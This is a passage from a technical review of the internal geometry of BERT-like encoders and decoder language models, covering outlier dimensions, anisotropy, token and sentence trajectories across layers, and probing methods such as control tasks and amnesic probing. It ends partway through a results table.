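The same paper traced the outliers to position. In RoBERTa-base, the same coordinate has the largest value in every hidden state and in nearly all the position vectors that the model adds to its input. In BERT-base, only the first position has such a vector, but after the first normalisation the outlier appears in every token. To test the link, the researchers trained RoBERTa-base from scratch with and without position vectors. The version without them had no outliers, but it was also a very poor language model because it couldn't use word order. Its perplexity (roughly the number of words the model is choosing between) was 354, compared with 4.3 for the version with position vectors. The outliers may have been missing because the model never learned the computations that need them.

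In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) found that the size of the outlier coordinates in BERT-base and RoBERTa-base correlated with how often a token occurs in the training text, far more than the size of random coordinates did. For one of BERT's two outliers, the correlation was highest in the middle layers, where disabling it also did the most damage. For the other, the correlation was high in the early layers, but disabling it did the most damage near the output. Puccetti and colleagues take this difference as a sign that position vectors and the learned normalisation weights may both play a role.

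They also retrained a smaller BERT on altered text:

| Training text | MNLI accuracy | With the most damaging outlier disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| About a tenth as many separators | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Many frequent tokens replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

Replacing frequent tokens nearly eliminated the damage, which supports the frequency explanation. But the altered text also made the model worse, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the change. The middle row fits their account poorly, because the separator is one of the most frequent tokens, yet making it rarer produced a more damaging outlier. They suggest that this model relied more heavily on its only outlier. They also found damaging outliers in an image transformer, which has no word frequencies.

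Frequency seems to matter less in at least one newer encoder. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tracked how far each token's input vector moved around its average during training, excluding the warm-up phase. In decoders, frequent tokens moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5. In EuroBERT, a multilingual encoder, the correlation was −0.2 for the small version and 0.1 for a larger one. They suggest that EuroBERT's training task and balanced mix of languages weaken the effect, though they still see a faint trace of it in the larger model.

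In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) argue that anisotropy requires neither rare words nor language. Models that read characters or bytes were also anisotropic, some more so than subword models. So were all the speech transformers they tested, with an average cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer. Most convolutional image networks, which don't use attention, were isotropic. In an untrained BERT layer, the output vectors were slightly more alike than the input vectors. But "inherent" is too strong, because two image transformers had low average cosines.

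To study the mechanism, Godey and colleagues used checkpoints from a retrained BERT. During training, the average query and the average key drifted in the same direction in the early layers and in opposite directions in the late ones. At the same time, attention became concentrated on fewer tokens.

The arithmetic of attention suggests which part of this drift matters. Write token i's query as q̄ + qᵢ and token j's key as k̄ + kⱼ, where q̄ and k̄ are the averages. The score is

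(q̄ + qᵢ) · (k̄ + kⱼ) = q̄·k̄ + qᵢ·k̄ + q̄·kⱼ + qᵢ·kⱼ

Adding the same amount for every j doesn't change the softmax, so the first two terms cancel, and the alignment of the two averages can't sharpen attention by itself. The third term can, and because it doesn't depend on i, a large average query makes every token attend to the same few targets. This happens often in BERT, usually with separators and punctuation as the targets. In an example from Puccetti and colleagues, the pattern disappeared when they disabled the outliers. Across 1,500 passages, tokens with larger outlier values also tended to receive more attention from all the others. A shared direction may help BERT by marking the tokens that every other token should attend to.

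None of this explains why the shared direction should lie along a single coordinate, since attention would work equally well if the whole space were rotated. But the learned scales and offsets of layer normalisation act on each coordinate separately, as does Adam, the usual training algorithm. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter decoder that was trained with an algorithm chosen to avoid favouring individual coordinates and lacks the usual outliers. This suggests that attention and frequency may explain why there is a cone, while normalisation and the training algorithm explain why it follows an axis.

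### Clusters inside the cone

In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) found isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces in models such as BERT, and argued that the space is isotropic within the clusters. If so, the cone reflects where the clusters lie, and BERT still uses the available directions to tell tokens apart.

Centring each cluster (subtracting its mean) makes this result partly automatic. For n vectors of equal length that sum to zero, the average cosine between different vectors is always −1/(n − 1), which is almost 0 for a large cluster. Even if half the vectors were at (1, 0) and half at (−1, 0), all on one line, the average would still be about 0. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues likewise argue in *IsoScore* that the average cosine of random vectors is not an appropriate measure of isotropy.

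*A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* (2021) provides more convincing evidence, using a measure other than cosine. Centring each cluster made BERT and RoBERTa almost isotropic. GPT-2 was still far from isotropic, which contradicts Cai and colleagues. The case for local isotropy therefore doesn't depend on cosine similarity, at least for the two encoders.

A perfectly even, or isotropic, space would not be desirable either. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) shows that a strictly isotropic space cannot contain clusters, and that strict isotropy therefore conflicts with training a linear classifier, which works best when each class occupies its own region. BERT's regions for word senses and parts of speech depart from isotropy in this useful way. A large offset shared by all tokens is also a departure from isotropy, but it does not help to separate them.

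### Newer encoders

ModernBERT and the encoder that *NeoBERT* (2025) introduces do not add position vectors to their input. If position vectors were the main cause of the cone, these models should be less anisotropic than BERT.

Measurements on Turkish encoders point the other way. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) compared a new encoder with three others on the same 400 sentences, averaging the hidden states of each sentence into one vector:

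| | Average cosine of random sentences | Variance on first component |
|---|---|---|
| BERTurk (original BERT design) | 0.785 | 6.3% |
| ModernBERT-TR | 0.923 | 9.2% |
| TabiBERT | 0.941 | 6.8% |
| MoganBert-TR | 0.984 | 8.2% |

The shares in the last column are so far below the cosines that the mean must have been subtracted before they were computed. The shares are also similar across the models, so the models differ mainly in the size of the shared mean. The paper suggests, without testing it, that BERTurk's lower cosine is a side effect of next-sentence prediction.

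These averages exaggerate the similarity of individual tokens. As *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) explains, averaging shrinks the differences between tokens but keeps what they all share, so longer texts look more alike. If tokens varied independently around a shared mean and every sentence had 20 of them, the 0.785 for BERTurk would correspond to a cosine of 0.15 between single tokens, and the 0.923 for ModernBERT-TR to 0.38. The real values may differ, because tokens in one sentence are not independent. The comparison also doesn't show whether the shared mean in the newer models lies along one coordinate or many.

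Modern decoders tend to be more anisotropic than BERT. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports average cosine similarities above 0.85 halfway through every decoder it tested. One-way attention probably does not cause this, because *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that letting a small Llama decoder attend in both directions made its hidden states more alike at every layer.

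Outliers in some decoders also account for much of the variance. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) counted the principal components needed to explain a given share of the variance at each layer. The number declined gradually with depth in BERT, but in the decoders GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia it dropped sharply to very few in the middle layers, at the same depth as unusually large outliers. BERT's outlier is mainly a constant offset at most layers, which is consistent with its small effect on distances.

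### What centring would change in the trajectories

Removing the outlier coordinates would change the cosines between a token's states at adjacent layers most. The size of the outliers can be estimated from Timkey and van Schijndel's figures, because a coordinate's average share of a hidden state's length is the square root of its average contribution to the cosine of random pairs. In the last two layers of RoBERTa-base, the main outlier is about 70% as long as the whole hidden state, and the second is just over 40%. These two coordinates alone would give an adjacent-layer cosine of about 0.66, even if the other 766 added nothing. Outliers could also inflate the results of the test for token clusters that counted pairs with a cosine above 0.9.

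Centring subtracts the same mean from every token at a layer, so it doesn't change the distance between any two of them. The distances in the "river bank" test therefore stay the same.

A constant offset cancels out of every step, so the outlier affects turning angles only when it changes from layer to layer. In BERT-base, the main outlier grows from about 10% of the hidden state's length at the input to 67% at layer 11, then drops to 50% at layer 12. If all hidden states are equally long and each step is 0.6 times that length, as in the random walk that matched BERT-base's length-to-chord ratio, this shared movement shifts each turning angle by at most about 4°. Most of the angles near 90° in BERT-base would therefore probably stay close to 90° after centring.

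The conclusion is less certain for the large models, because movement shared by all tokens may cause many of their flat angles. Suppose the token-specific parts of two successive steps each have length 1 and are at right angles, and the outlier coordinate rises by 0.5 in both steps. The cosine between the steps is then 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, an angle of 78°, just below the 80° cutoff for flat angles. BERT-large had about five flat angles among each word's 23 turns. If these flat angles fall at the same layers for nearly every word, centring each layer should remove most of them.

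Standardising needs more care than centring. Using a separate standard deviation for each layer changes the unit of measurement between the start and end of a step. A token whose coordinate stays 4 above the mean would appear to move from 2 to 4 if the standard deviation fell from 2 to 1. Using one set of standard deviations for all layers avoids this and still prevents a highly variable coordinate from dominating the angles.

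## Whether the training objective decides the shape of the path

The shape of a token's path through BERT could come from the architecture or from the training objective. The main argument for the architecture is that normalisation confines hidden states to something like a sphere. A random walk on a sphere has about the same length-to-chord ratio as the paths in BERT-base, even though it involves no training. The argument for the objective is that a model trained to restore the current word needs different information in its last layers than one trained to predict the next word.

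Comparing published models is a poor way to tell whether the training objective decides the shape of the path, because BERT and GPT-2 differ in attention direction, order of normalisation and training text as well as in objective.

### One architecture, three objectives

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, removed most of these differences. They trained three copies of a six-layer transformer with 512 numbers per hidden state, one to restore masked words, one to predict the next word, and one to encode English sentences for translation into German. All three started from the same random parameters and learned from the same 5.8 million English sentences. The findings held for other amounts of data, for French and for other starting parameters.

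At each layer, they measured how much a hidden state reveals about the token that entered the model at that position. Mutual information expresses this in bits:

I(T; C) = Σ p(t, c) log₂ ( p(t, c) / (p(t) p(c)) )

Here t is the token and c is the cluster that contains its hidden state. Voita and colleagues used clusters because hidden states almost never repeat exactly. At each layer, they sorted the hidden states from 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens into 10,000 clusters.

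Suppose the text contained only "is" and "was", equally often. If every cluster held just one of the two words, the mutual information would be 1 bit. If each cluster were 90% one word, it would be 0.53 bits, and if every cluster were an even mixture, it would be 0.

Information about the input token fell from layer to layer in the next-word model and, much less sharply, in the translation model. In the masked-word model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call these two stages "context encoding" and "token reconstruction".

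A layer can't restore information that the whole sentence has lost, but a single token can regain information from its neighbours. In this test the words were intact, so the input token was also the word the model had to predict. When Voita and colleagues looked only at words that the training program had replaced at random, information about the input token fell while information about the original word rose. The upper layers therefore move towards the word the model predicts, which for an intact word is usually the input word.

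Estimating mutual information from clusters is imprecise, so they checked the result another way. They mixed 1,000 occurrences of a word with 9,000 occurrences of the ten words most similar to it, and counted how often a hidden state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. Averaged over 100 words, the results followed nearly the same curves as the mutual information estimates.

The next-word model uses only earlier tokens, so comparing it with the masked-word model mixes the effect of the objective with that of the direction of attention. Comparing the masked-word model with the translation model avoids this problem because both use the whole sentence. Of these two, only the masked-word model recovers the token, which is good evidence that the objective determines what the last layers do. However, the masked-word model trained for a fixed million steps, while the others trained until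 they converged.

At least one difference between the models evidently comes from corrupted training input rather than from the prediction task itself. Rare tokens had an extreme influence on other tokens in the next-word model and in the first layer of the translation model, but not in the lower layers of the masked-word model. This influence disappeared when Voita and colleagues trained the first two models with 10% of the input tokens replaced at random.

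### What a return does to the path

A path that turns back gets longer while its ends get closer together, so R rises. Eight steps forward and four back along a line give a length of 12, a chord of 4 and an R of 3. A path in BERT-base can't double back along a line like this, because nearly all its turning angles are close to 90°.

A return can also be spread over many directions. Take 12 steps of length 1, with the first eight all at right angles to each other, so that they end √8 ≈ 2.83 from the start. Let each of the last four steps have a component of 0.38 back towards the start and be otherwise random. The chord is then about

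√( (2.83 − 4 × 0.38)² + 4 × (1 − 0.38²) ) ≈ 2.27

This gives an R of 5.3, which matches the 5.29 that Di Sipio and colleagues measured in BERT-base. The typical turning angles are 90° among the first eight steps, 98° where the path turns back, and 82° among the last four. All three are between 80° and 100°, so token reconstruction could produce BERT-base's high R without an obvious bend.

A random walk on a sphere produces the same R without any reconstruction. Neighbouring steps cancel most in such a walk, whereas late steps cancel early ones in a return caused by reconstruction. R combines all 66 pairs of a token's steps into one number, so it cannot show which pattern occurred, but the cosines between the individual pairs would distinguish them.

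Mutual information also doesn't measure location. A final hidden state can contain enough information to identify "bank" while lying far from the vector that "bank" started with. Voita and colleagues' result therefore makes it plausible that hidden states move back toward their starting vectors, but doesn't establish that they do.

Comparing intact words with randomly replaced ones would test, without a new model, whether the training objective decides the shape of the path. If "apple" replaces "hairy" in "my dog is hairy" and BERT restores "hairy", the path should start at "apple" and end near "hairy". In the example above, R falls from 5.3 to 3.2 when the last four steps point towards a new place instead of back to the start. R should therefore be lower for replaced words than for intact ones if the training objective decides the shape, and much the same for both if R reflects confinement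 to a sphere.

### Straighter sentences in next-word models

Most work on how the objective affects geometry concerns sentence trajectories, which run from word to word at one layer. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, proposed that next-word training straightens these paths because a model could then predict by extrapolation. If xₖ is the hidden state of word k, extending a straight path gives

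xₖ₊₁ ≈ xₖ + (xₖ − xₖ₋₁)

The idea comes from vision researchers, who found that the human visual system straightens the path of natural videos. AlexNet, an early image-classification network, did not do this, so they suspected that straightening requires a predictive objective.

Hosseini and Fedorenko measured the turning angle between successive word-to-word steps in 8,408 English sentences of 6 to 19 words. They averaged the angles over each sentence and compared each layer with the first. Their main model was GPT2-XL, a decoder with 48 layers.

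The chance level for these angles is 120°, not 90°. Even if the hidden states of successive words are unrelated, two neighbouring steps share a point, the end of one and the start of the other, which gives them an average cosine of −0.5. Artificial sentences made of random points averaged 119.99°.

GPT2-XL starts at about 120°. The angle falls to a minimum in the middle layers and then, for many sentences, rises again. The conference poster by Hosseini and Fedorenko puts the average drop at about 8°. Several controls connect the drop to training:

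- An untrained GPT2-XL showed no systematic change across layers.
- Among five GPT-2 models with 82 million to 1.6 billion parameters, larger models straightened sentences more.
- A 12-layer model trained on 1 million words barely straightened them. Models trained on 10 and 100 million words did so progressively more, but a billion words brought no further drop relative to the first layer.
- Two other transformer decoders and RWKV, a recurrent network, showed the same general pattern, but only after training.

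The result for RWKV suggests that straightening doesn't depend on the transformer architecture. In GPT2-XL, though, it depends on attention, since disabling part of the attention computation in an early layer weakened straightening, while disabling a feed-forward network did not.

Hosseini and Fedorenko also gave GPT2-XL the first three tokens of 5,815 sentences and had it generate the next seven. From about layer 7 onwards, these continuations had straighter paths than the original human-written ones.

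These results show that next-word training straightens the paths of sentences, but not that the models extrapolate. The average angle between steps falls by 8°, from 120° to 112°, so the next step still points partly backwards on average. If all steps had equal length, predicting the next state by repeating the last step would give nearly three times the squared error of predicting no movement.

A simpler explanation is that the hidden states of successive words become more alike. If a sentence's path behaved like the random walk on a sphere, an angle of 120° would correspond to a cosine of 0 between neighbouring words, and an angle of 112° to a cosine of 0.25. Any slowly changing information, such as the topic, would raise this cosine. Hosseini and Fedorenko acknowledge that their results are consistent with both this possibility and true next-state prediction.

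*Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) argues against extrapolation more directly. At the layer it identifies as predictive, the direction of one step hardly persists into the next. The paper concludes that language models learn short stretches of continuity because human writing contains them, and that the models do not use the trajectory in their own processing. Hosseini and colleagues also found that straightening depends on the text. In the decoder Gemma-2-27B, it peaked in layers 15 to 25 and was weaker for random text.

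### Encoders on the same measure

The supplement to the 2023 paper includes BERT-large. The model's sentence trajectories straighten only in the later layers, and the correlation between bending and how unexpected the words are also appears there. On the poster, Hosseini and Fedorenko state that bidirectional models with masked-word training do not show the same pattern as next-word models. In the paper, they are more cautious and say they had not evaluated other training objectives. BERT-large differs from GPT2-XL in too many ways for this one comparison to show whether the training objective causes the difference.

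Straightening in late layers is also hard to reconcile with token reconstruction. If the last layers move every hidden state back towards its own word, neighbouring words should become less alike and the angles should rise towards 120°. Perhaps the two effects occur at different depths, or reconstruction restores a word's identity without removing what it shares with its neighbours.

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) applied the same curvature measure to BERT-base, Pythia-410M and Mamba-370M. Pythia is a decoder, and Mamba predicts the next word using a recurrent design instead of attention. On Wikipedia text, their measures of representation quality changed markedly in the middle layers of Pythia and Mamba but stayed more stable in BERT. They attribute this difference to the training objective, partly because image transformers that predict the next piece of a picture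 also compress their representations in the middle layers.

Mamba's resemblance to Pythia is further evidence that attention itself doesn't cause the contrast with BERT. But unlike BERT, both models process text from left to right, and they also differ from it in size, training data and normalisation. Any of these differences could explain the contrast as well as the training objective could.

### Bending and uncertainty about the next word

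A path could be straighter in next-word models without affecting their predictions. In 2026, *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* tested for such an effect in two decoders, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the next-word probabilities:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The entropy of a model's prediction is 3 bits when the model divides its probability evenly among eight words, and 0 when it puts all its probability on one word.

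Entropy tended to be higher when the path bent more sharply over the last few words. The correlation was strongest in the middle layers, near the depth where sentence paths are straightest, but even there it was only about 0.15, so bending accounted for roughly 2% of the variation in entropy. In Pythia, the correlation was weak at first and rose sharply about 0.7% of the way through training, when paths in the middle layers also began to straighten.

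The researchers then changed the bending directly. At a middle layer, they shifted one token's hidden state by a fifth of the distance to the next token's state, let the model continue, and recorded the change in entropy. They repeated this 300 times per token with different directions:

| Directions of the shift | Effect of bending on entropy |
|---|---|
| Any direction in the full space | none reliable |
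| A random two-dimensional subspace | none reliable |
| Main directions of variation across all texts | none reliable |
| Main directions of the text's own steps | reliable |
| The plane of the two most recent steps | strongest |

This shows that bending in some directions doesn't make a decoder uncertain. But it doesn't fully isolate the effect of bending. The plane of the last two steps also contains information about the last few words, so a shift within that plane changes that information as well as the angle.

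In a third experiment, the researchers trained small GPT-2 models on 100 million tokens with a penalty on bending in layers 7 and 8. These models had slightly lower entropy on all three test datasets, while models rewarded for bending had higher entropy on two of the three. The comparison covered only sentences in which both the penalty and the reward had changed the bending as intended. Performance on held-out text stayed about the same, so the models with straighter paths were more confident but did not predict better.

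This evidence supports a modest role for straightness in next-word prediction. BERT predicts masked words instead, so the closest equivalent test would be whether bending in the path around a masked position affects BERT's uncertainty about the missing word.

### Layer trajectories in decoders

Next-word training also seems to straighten a token's path through the layers. In *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) studied more than 30 decoders on 1,200 prompts from standard benchmarks. To compute their line-shape score, they rescaled every step to length 1, then divided the number of steps by the distance between the ends of the rescaled path. A straight path scores 1, and less straight paths score higher. Trained models averaged 4.25, while the same designs with random weights averaged 6.54.

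By the √N rule, steps in random directions would give a score of 6.54 in a model of about 43 layers, a plausible depth for these decoders. At that depth, a score of 4.25 requires an average cosine of 0.03 between all pairs of steps. Training makes the steps point in slightly similar directions, whereas in BERT-base they slightly cancel each other.

This contrast fits the idea that masked-word training brings a token back to its starting point. Normalisation could explain it equally well, because recent decoders usually don't confine hidden states to a sphere. The decoder study included untrained models for comparison, while Di Sipio and colleagues compared BERT with artificial random steps. An untrained BERT might have the same R as a trained one.

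Pandey and colleagues report much smaller turning angles for three decoders. The angles depend on the kind of prompt, from 0.27 radians (15°) for changes of wording to 0.83 (48°) for reasoning. Analogies fall in between, at 31° to 35°, although the paper's abstract groups them with reasoning. With random weights, the gaps between kinds of prompt shrank to less than 0.05 radians (3°). Training therefore accounts for the gaps, but this control doesn't show whether training also lowers the angles overall.

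These figures can't be set beside those for BERT and RoBERTa as they stand, because the studies define their paths differently:

| | Models | Whose path | Input vector | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Di Sipio and colleagues | encoders and others | one word | included | R and turning angles |
| Aubry and colleagues | decoders | one token | included | R after rescaling every step to length 1 |
| Pandey and colleagues | decoders | average of a prompt's tokens | included | turning angles |
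| *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* | one decoder | one word | left out | R and 1 minus the cosine |

Averaging probably matters most for the small angles. In the example where each step has a shared part and an individual part, averaging ten tokens would lower the typical angle from 84° to 58°. The prompts had 5 to 15 tokens, so a fair comparison would measure each token separately.

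Rescaling the steps matters most when their lengths are unequal. Aubry and colleagues found that the hidden states of most trained decoders grow exponentially with depth. If each step were 20% longer than the last, 43 steps in random directions would give a line-shape score of about 6.6 but an ordinary R of about 3.3, because the last few steps would dominate the path. In BERT-base, where the steps are nearly equal, the two measures are almost the same.

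A path can look straight only because the hidden states grow longer. In the doubling example, the token doesn't move once each state is rescaled to length 1. BERT's hidden states are recorded after normalisation, which largely removes such growth. A comparison should therefore measure decoder paths both as they are and after rescaling every state to the same length. It should also leave out the extra normalisation that many decoders apply after their last layer, which adds a jump that no layer produces.

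Finally, each result needs a random baseline for its own depth, and encoders and decoders need the same centring.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

Comparing an encoder with a decoder trained on the same text would control for data and size, but it would still change the direction of attention and the objective together. Training an intermediate model would separate them:

| Model | Attention | Task |
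|---|---|---|
| A | both directions | restore masked words |
| B | earlier tokens only | restore masked words |
| C | earlier tokens only | predict the next word |

Models A and B differ only in the direction of attention. Models B and C differ in the task, because B has to produce the word at the current position and C the word after it. Model C would need the same share of corrupted input as the others, since Voita and colleagues showed that corruption has effects of its own. (A fourth combination, next-word prediction with attention in both directions, would be pointless because the model could simply read the answer.)

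Each model would need one version that normalises after the addition and one that normalises before it, plus an untrained copy of each. All of them should have the same vocabulary and depth and be tested on the same sentences. The researchers would then follow individual tokens and record R, the turning angles and the cosines between all pairs of steps.

If token reconstruction lengthens the path relative to its chord, A and B should have a higher R than C whether the models normalise before or after the addition, and their late steps should cancel their early ones. If confinement to a sphere lengthens it, R should be higher in every model that normalises after the addition, whatever its task, and even before training. Comparing the same models would also show whether the task or one-way attention makes sentence trajectories straighten in the middle layers.

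Ettin, a 2025 suite of paired encoders and decoders, would be a convenient starting point. Comparing its pairs could show whether encoders and decoders still differ when trained on the same data, but attributing a difference to the objective would also require a model like B.

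## Whether probes find linguistic structure or supply it

Most of the evidence for trees and separate subspaces comes from probes that researchers train on labeled sentences. A probe may have learned the grammar from those labels rather than found it in the hidden states, or it may rely on something that only correlates with the tree. The obvious candidate is how close words are in the sentence, since linking each word to the next recovers almost half the edges in the Penn Treebank.

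### Control tasks

A hidden state nearly always reveals which word it represents. A probe with enough parameters could memorise a part of speech for each word, such as noun for "dog" and verb for "is", and score well even if the hidden states encoded only the identity of each word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure whether a probe finds linguistic structure or supplies it. Their control task for parts of speech gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. If "dog" gets the tag "adverb", the correct answer for "dog" is always "adverb". Knowledge of grammar doesn't help, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

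A second control task, for syntactic heads, randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of three rules. A word's head is either the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last word of the sentence. If "dog" is assigned the third rule, its head in "my dog is hairy" is "hairy".

Hewitt and Liang ran these tests on the first layer of ELMo, not on BERT:

| | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
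|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear probe | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech, neural probe | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Heads, bilinear probe | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Heads, neural probe | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

The neural probes have one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and the bilinear probe scores each pair of words with a single matrix. The neural probe that predicts each word's head learned the arbitrary rules slightly better than the real grammar, so its 92.3% accuracy is little evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer of the part-of-speech probe to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

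Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because word identity is easier to decode from that layer.

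*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible solver is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that hidden states can't encode random labels, since a random tag depends only on the word, and hidden states do identify the word. One probe in that paper reached 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

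*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit both the probe and the labels. A probe that memorises a long list takes many bits to transmit, so it scores badly even if it is accurate.

This objection applies less to the structural probe than to a large neural probe, because the structural probe is a single matrix. The comparison with random weights in multilingual BERT is also evidence against memorisation. Random layers still pass on each word's identity and position, but the probe recovered far fewer edges from them than from trained layers. The comparison doesn't show that the additional information in trained layers is purely grammatical, however, because BERT also learns during training which words tend to go together in meaning.

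### Sentences made of nonsense words

A probe could link "dog" and "hairy" through their related meanings, without using any grammar. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained probes on ordinary English and tested them on sentences with such clues removed. They replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words that had regular English endings, but kept the function words and the syntax tree the same. For example, "my dog is hairy" might become "my blarn is throof".

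They tested the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 (a decoder). For the structural probe, they measured how well the predicted distances correlated with the true ones. Their baseline ignores the words and, for each sentence length, predicts the tree made of the most common edges in the training data. The table gives each encoder's lead over this baseline:

| | Ordinary sentences | Nonsense words | Reduction in lead |
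|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.078 | 0.037 | 53% |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.074 | 0.017 | 77% |

The baseline scores the same on both sets of sentences, so the correlation itself fell by 0.041 for BERT and 0.057 for RoBERTa. GPT-2's score fell to 0.580, just below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to the next.

A second probe had the same mathematical form but was trained to get the spanning tree right, not every distance. With this probe, the three models recovered 15.4 percentage points fewer edges on average when the words were nonsense, but BERT stayed 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that combined fixed word vectors with BERT's position vectors. A good part of BERT's tree structure therefore remains without familiar words, at least for a probe trained only to recover which words are linked.

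The test probably exaggerates how much the probes depend on meaning. Replacing a real verb with an invented one also removes grammatical information specific to that verb, such as the fact that "gave" can take two objects. Neither BERT nor the probes saw the invented words in training. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell say that the drop may reflect a weakness of the probes rather than the models, and that a fair test would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but they didn't have enough invented words to do this.

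They also warn that the target itself is easy to predict. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees if the edges have no labels or directions, and some are far more common than others. With directions and 36 possible labels, there are about a billion.

### Relations that are easy or hard to recover

Vigneaux and colleagues published a more detailed test in August 2026. They calculated the share of edges that a structural probe recovers for each of 42 grammatical relations in the Penn Treebank.

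Two properties of a relation predict most of the variation in scores. One is linear distance, the number of places between the two words in the sentence, and the other is how varied the relation's heads are. Frequency does not determine the score, since passive auxiliaries ("was eaten") and adverbial clauses ("left because it rained") are about equally common but near opposite ends of the ranking.

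The measure of variety is an entropy that takes similarity into account:

H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y)

Here p(x) is the share of the relation's edges that have the word x as their head. Z(x, y) is the cosine between the fixed vectors for x and y, with negative values set to zero. Suppose a relation has two heads, each in half of its edges. If the cosine between their vectors is 0, H is 1 bit. If the cosine is 0.8, H falls to −log₂(0.5 + 0.4) ≈ 0.15 bits, because the two heads are almost interchangeable.

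For BERT-base, the fitted formula for the share of edges recovered is

share ≈ 1.045 − 0.252 m + 0.163 s − 0.082 H

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of linear distance. Doubling all the distances in a relation lowers the predicted share by 17 percentage points, and an extra bit of variety among the heads lowers it by 8. The variety of the dependents had no comparable effect. The formula accounts for 74% of the variation between relations, and the pattern is similar in other models:

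| | All edges recovered | Variation explained | Doubling the distance | One more bit of head variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 81.5% | 74% | −17 points | −8 points |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 78.8% | 61% | −16 | −7 |
| ModernBERT-base | 76.2% | 70% | −15 | −6 |
| GPT-2 (decoder) | 77.6% | 74% | −15 | −8 |
| GPT-J (decoder) | 78.3% | 75% | −13 | −7 |

ModernBERT scored below both decoders, which weakens the idea that trees are always easier to recover from encoders.

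Nearness makes an edge much easier to recover, but the probe must use something else to identify long edges. A detector of neighbouring words would miss every edge that spans more than one place. In both adverbial clauses and clausal complements ("I think he needs cookies"), a tenth of the edges span 17 places or more. Adverbial clauses have the worst scores of all, but clausal complements score in the middle of the range, and distance hardly affects how often the probe recovers them.

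The effect of head variety counts more heavily against a strong version of the tree claim. If BERT represented "subject of" as an abstract relation, it shouldn't matter whether the verbs resemble each other. Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect as a limit on abstraction in language models. It could also be a limit of the probe, because one matrix has to fit all the heads, and varied heads are harder to fit. The result was nearly the same when they measured similarity with BERT's own vectors, but this doesn't show which explanation is right.

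They also applied the probe to a RoBERTa trained on shuffled sentences, from which it recovered at most 9.3% of edges. This score is suspiciously low, and may reflect a technical fault rather than the probe's inability to supply the tree. Choosing edges at random would recover about 2/n of the tree in an n-word sentence, or 9.5% for 21 words, and Hewitt and Manning recovered 26.8% from ELMo's word vectors without any context. A model trained on shuffled text should still encode which words it is given. The comparison with random weights is therefore a safer control.

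These results support only a weaker claim than the original. A single matrix can recover much of the syntax tree from BERT's hidden states, including many links between distant words, but how well it recovers a link depends on which words the link connects and how far apart they are.

### Removing information from BERT

To test whether BERT also uses the information that probes can read, researchers change a hidden state in a controlled way, run the rest of the model from there, and observe how its predictions change.

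Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical properties from BERT-base's final hidden states. They trained a linear classifier to read the property and erased the directions it used. If w is such a direction, with length 1, the erased state is

h′ = h − (h · w) w

Removing the component of h = (2, 3) along w = (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−0.16, 0.12). They then trained a new classifier on what remained and repeated the process until no classifier could do better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions.

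Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the experiment with two more precise methods. Mean projection erases one direction per label, which runs from the average of all other hidden states to the average for that label. LEACE provably removes everything that a linear classifier could use. The table combines the two studies. BERT's accuracy at identifying the words was 94% before any removal:

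| Property removed | Method | Directions | Accuracy afterwards | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical relation | repeated classifiers | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Type of grammatical relation | mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
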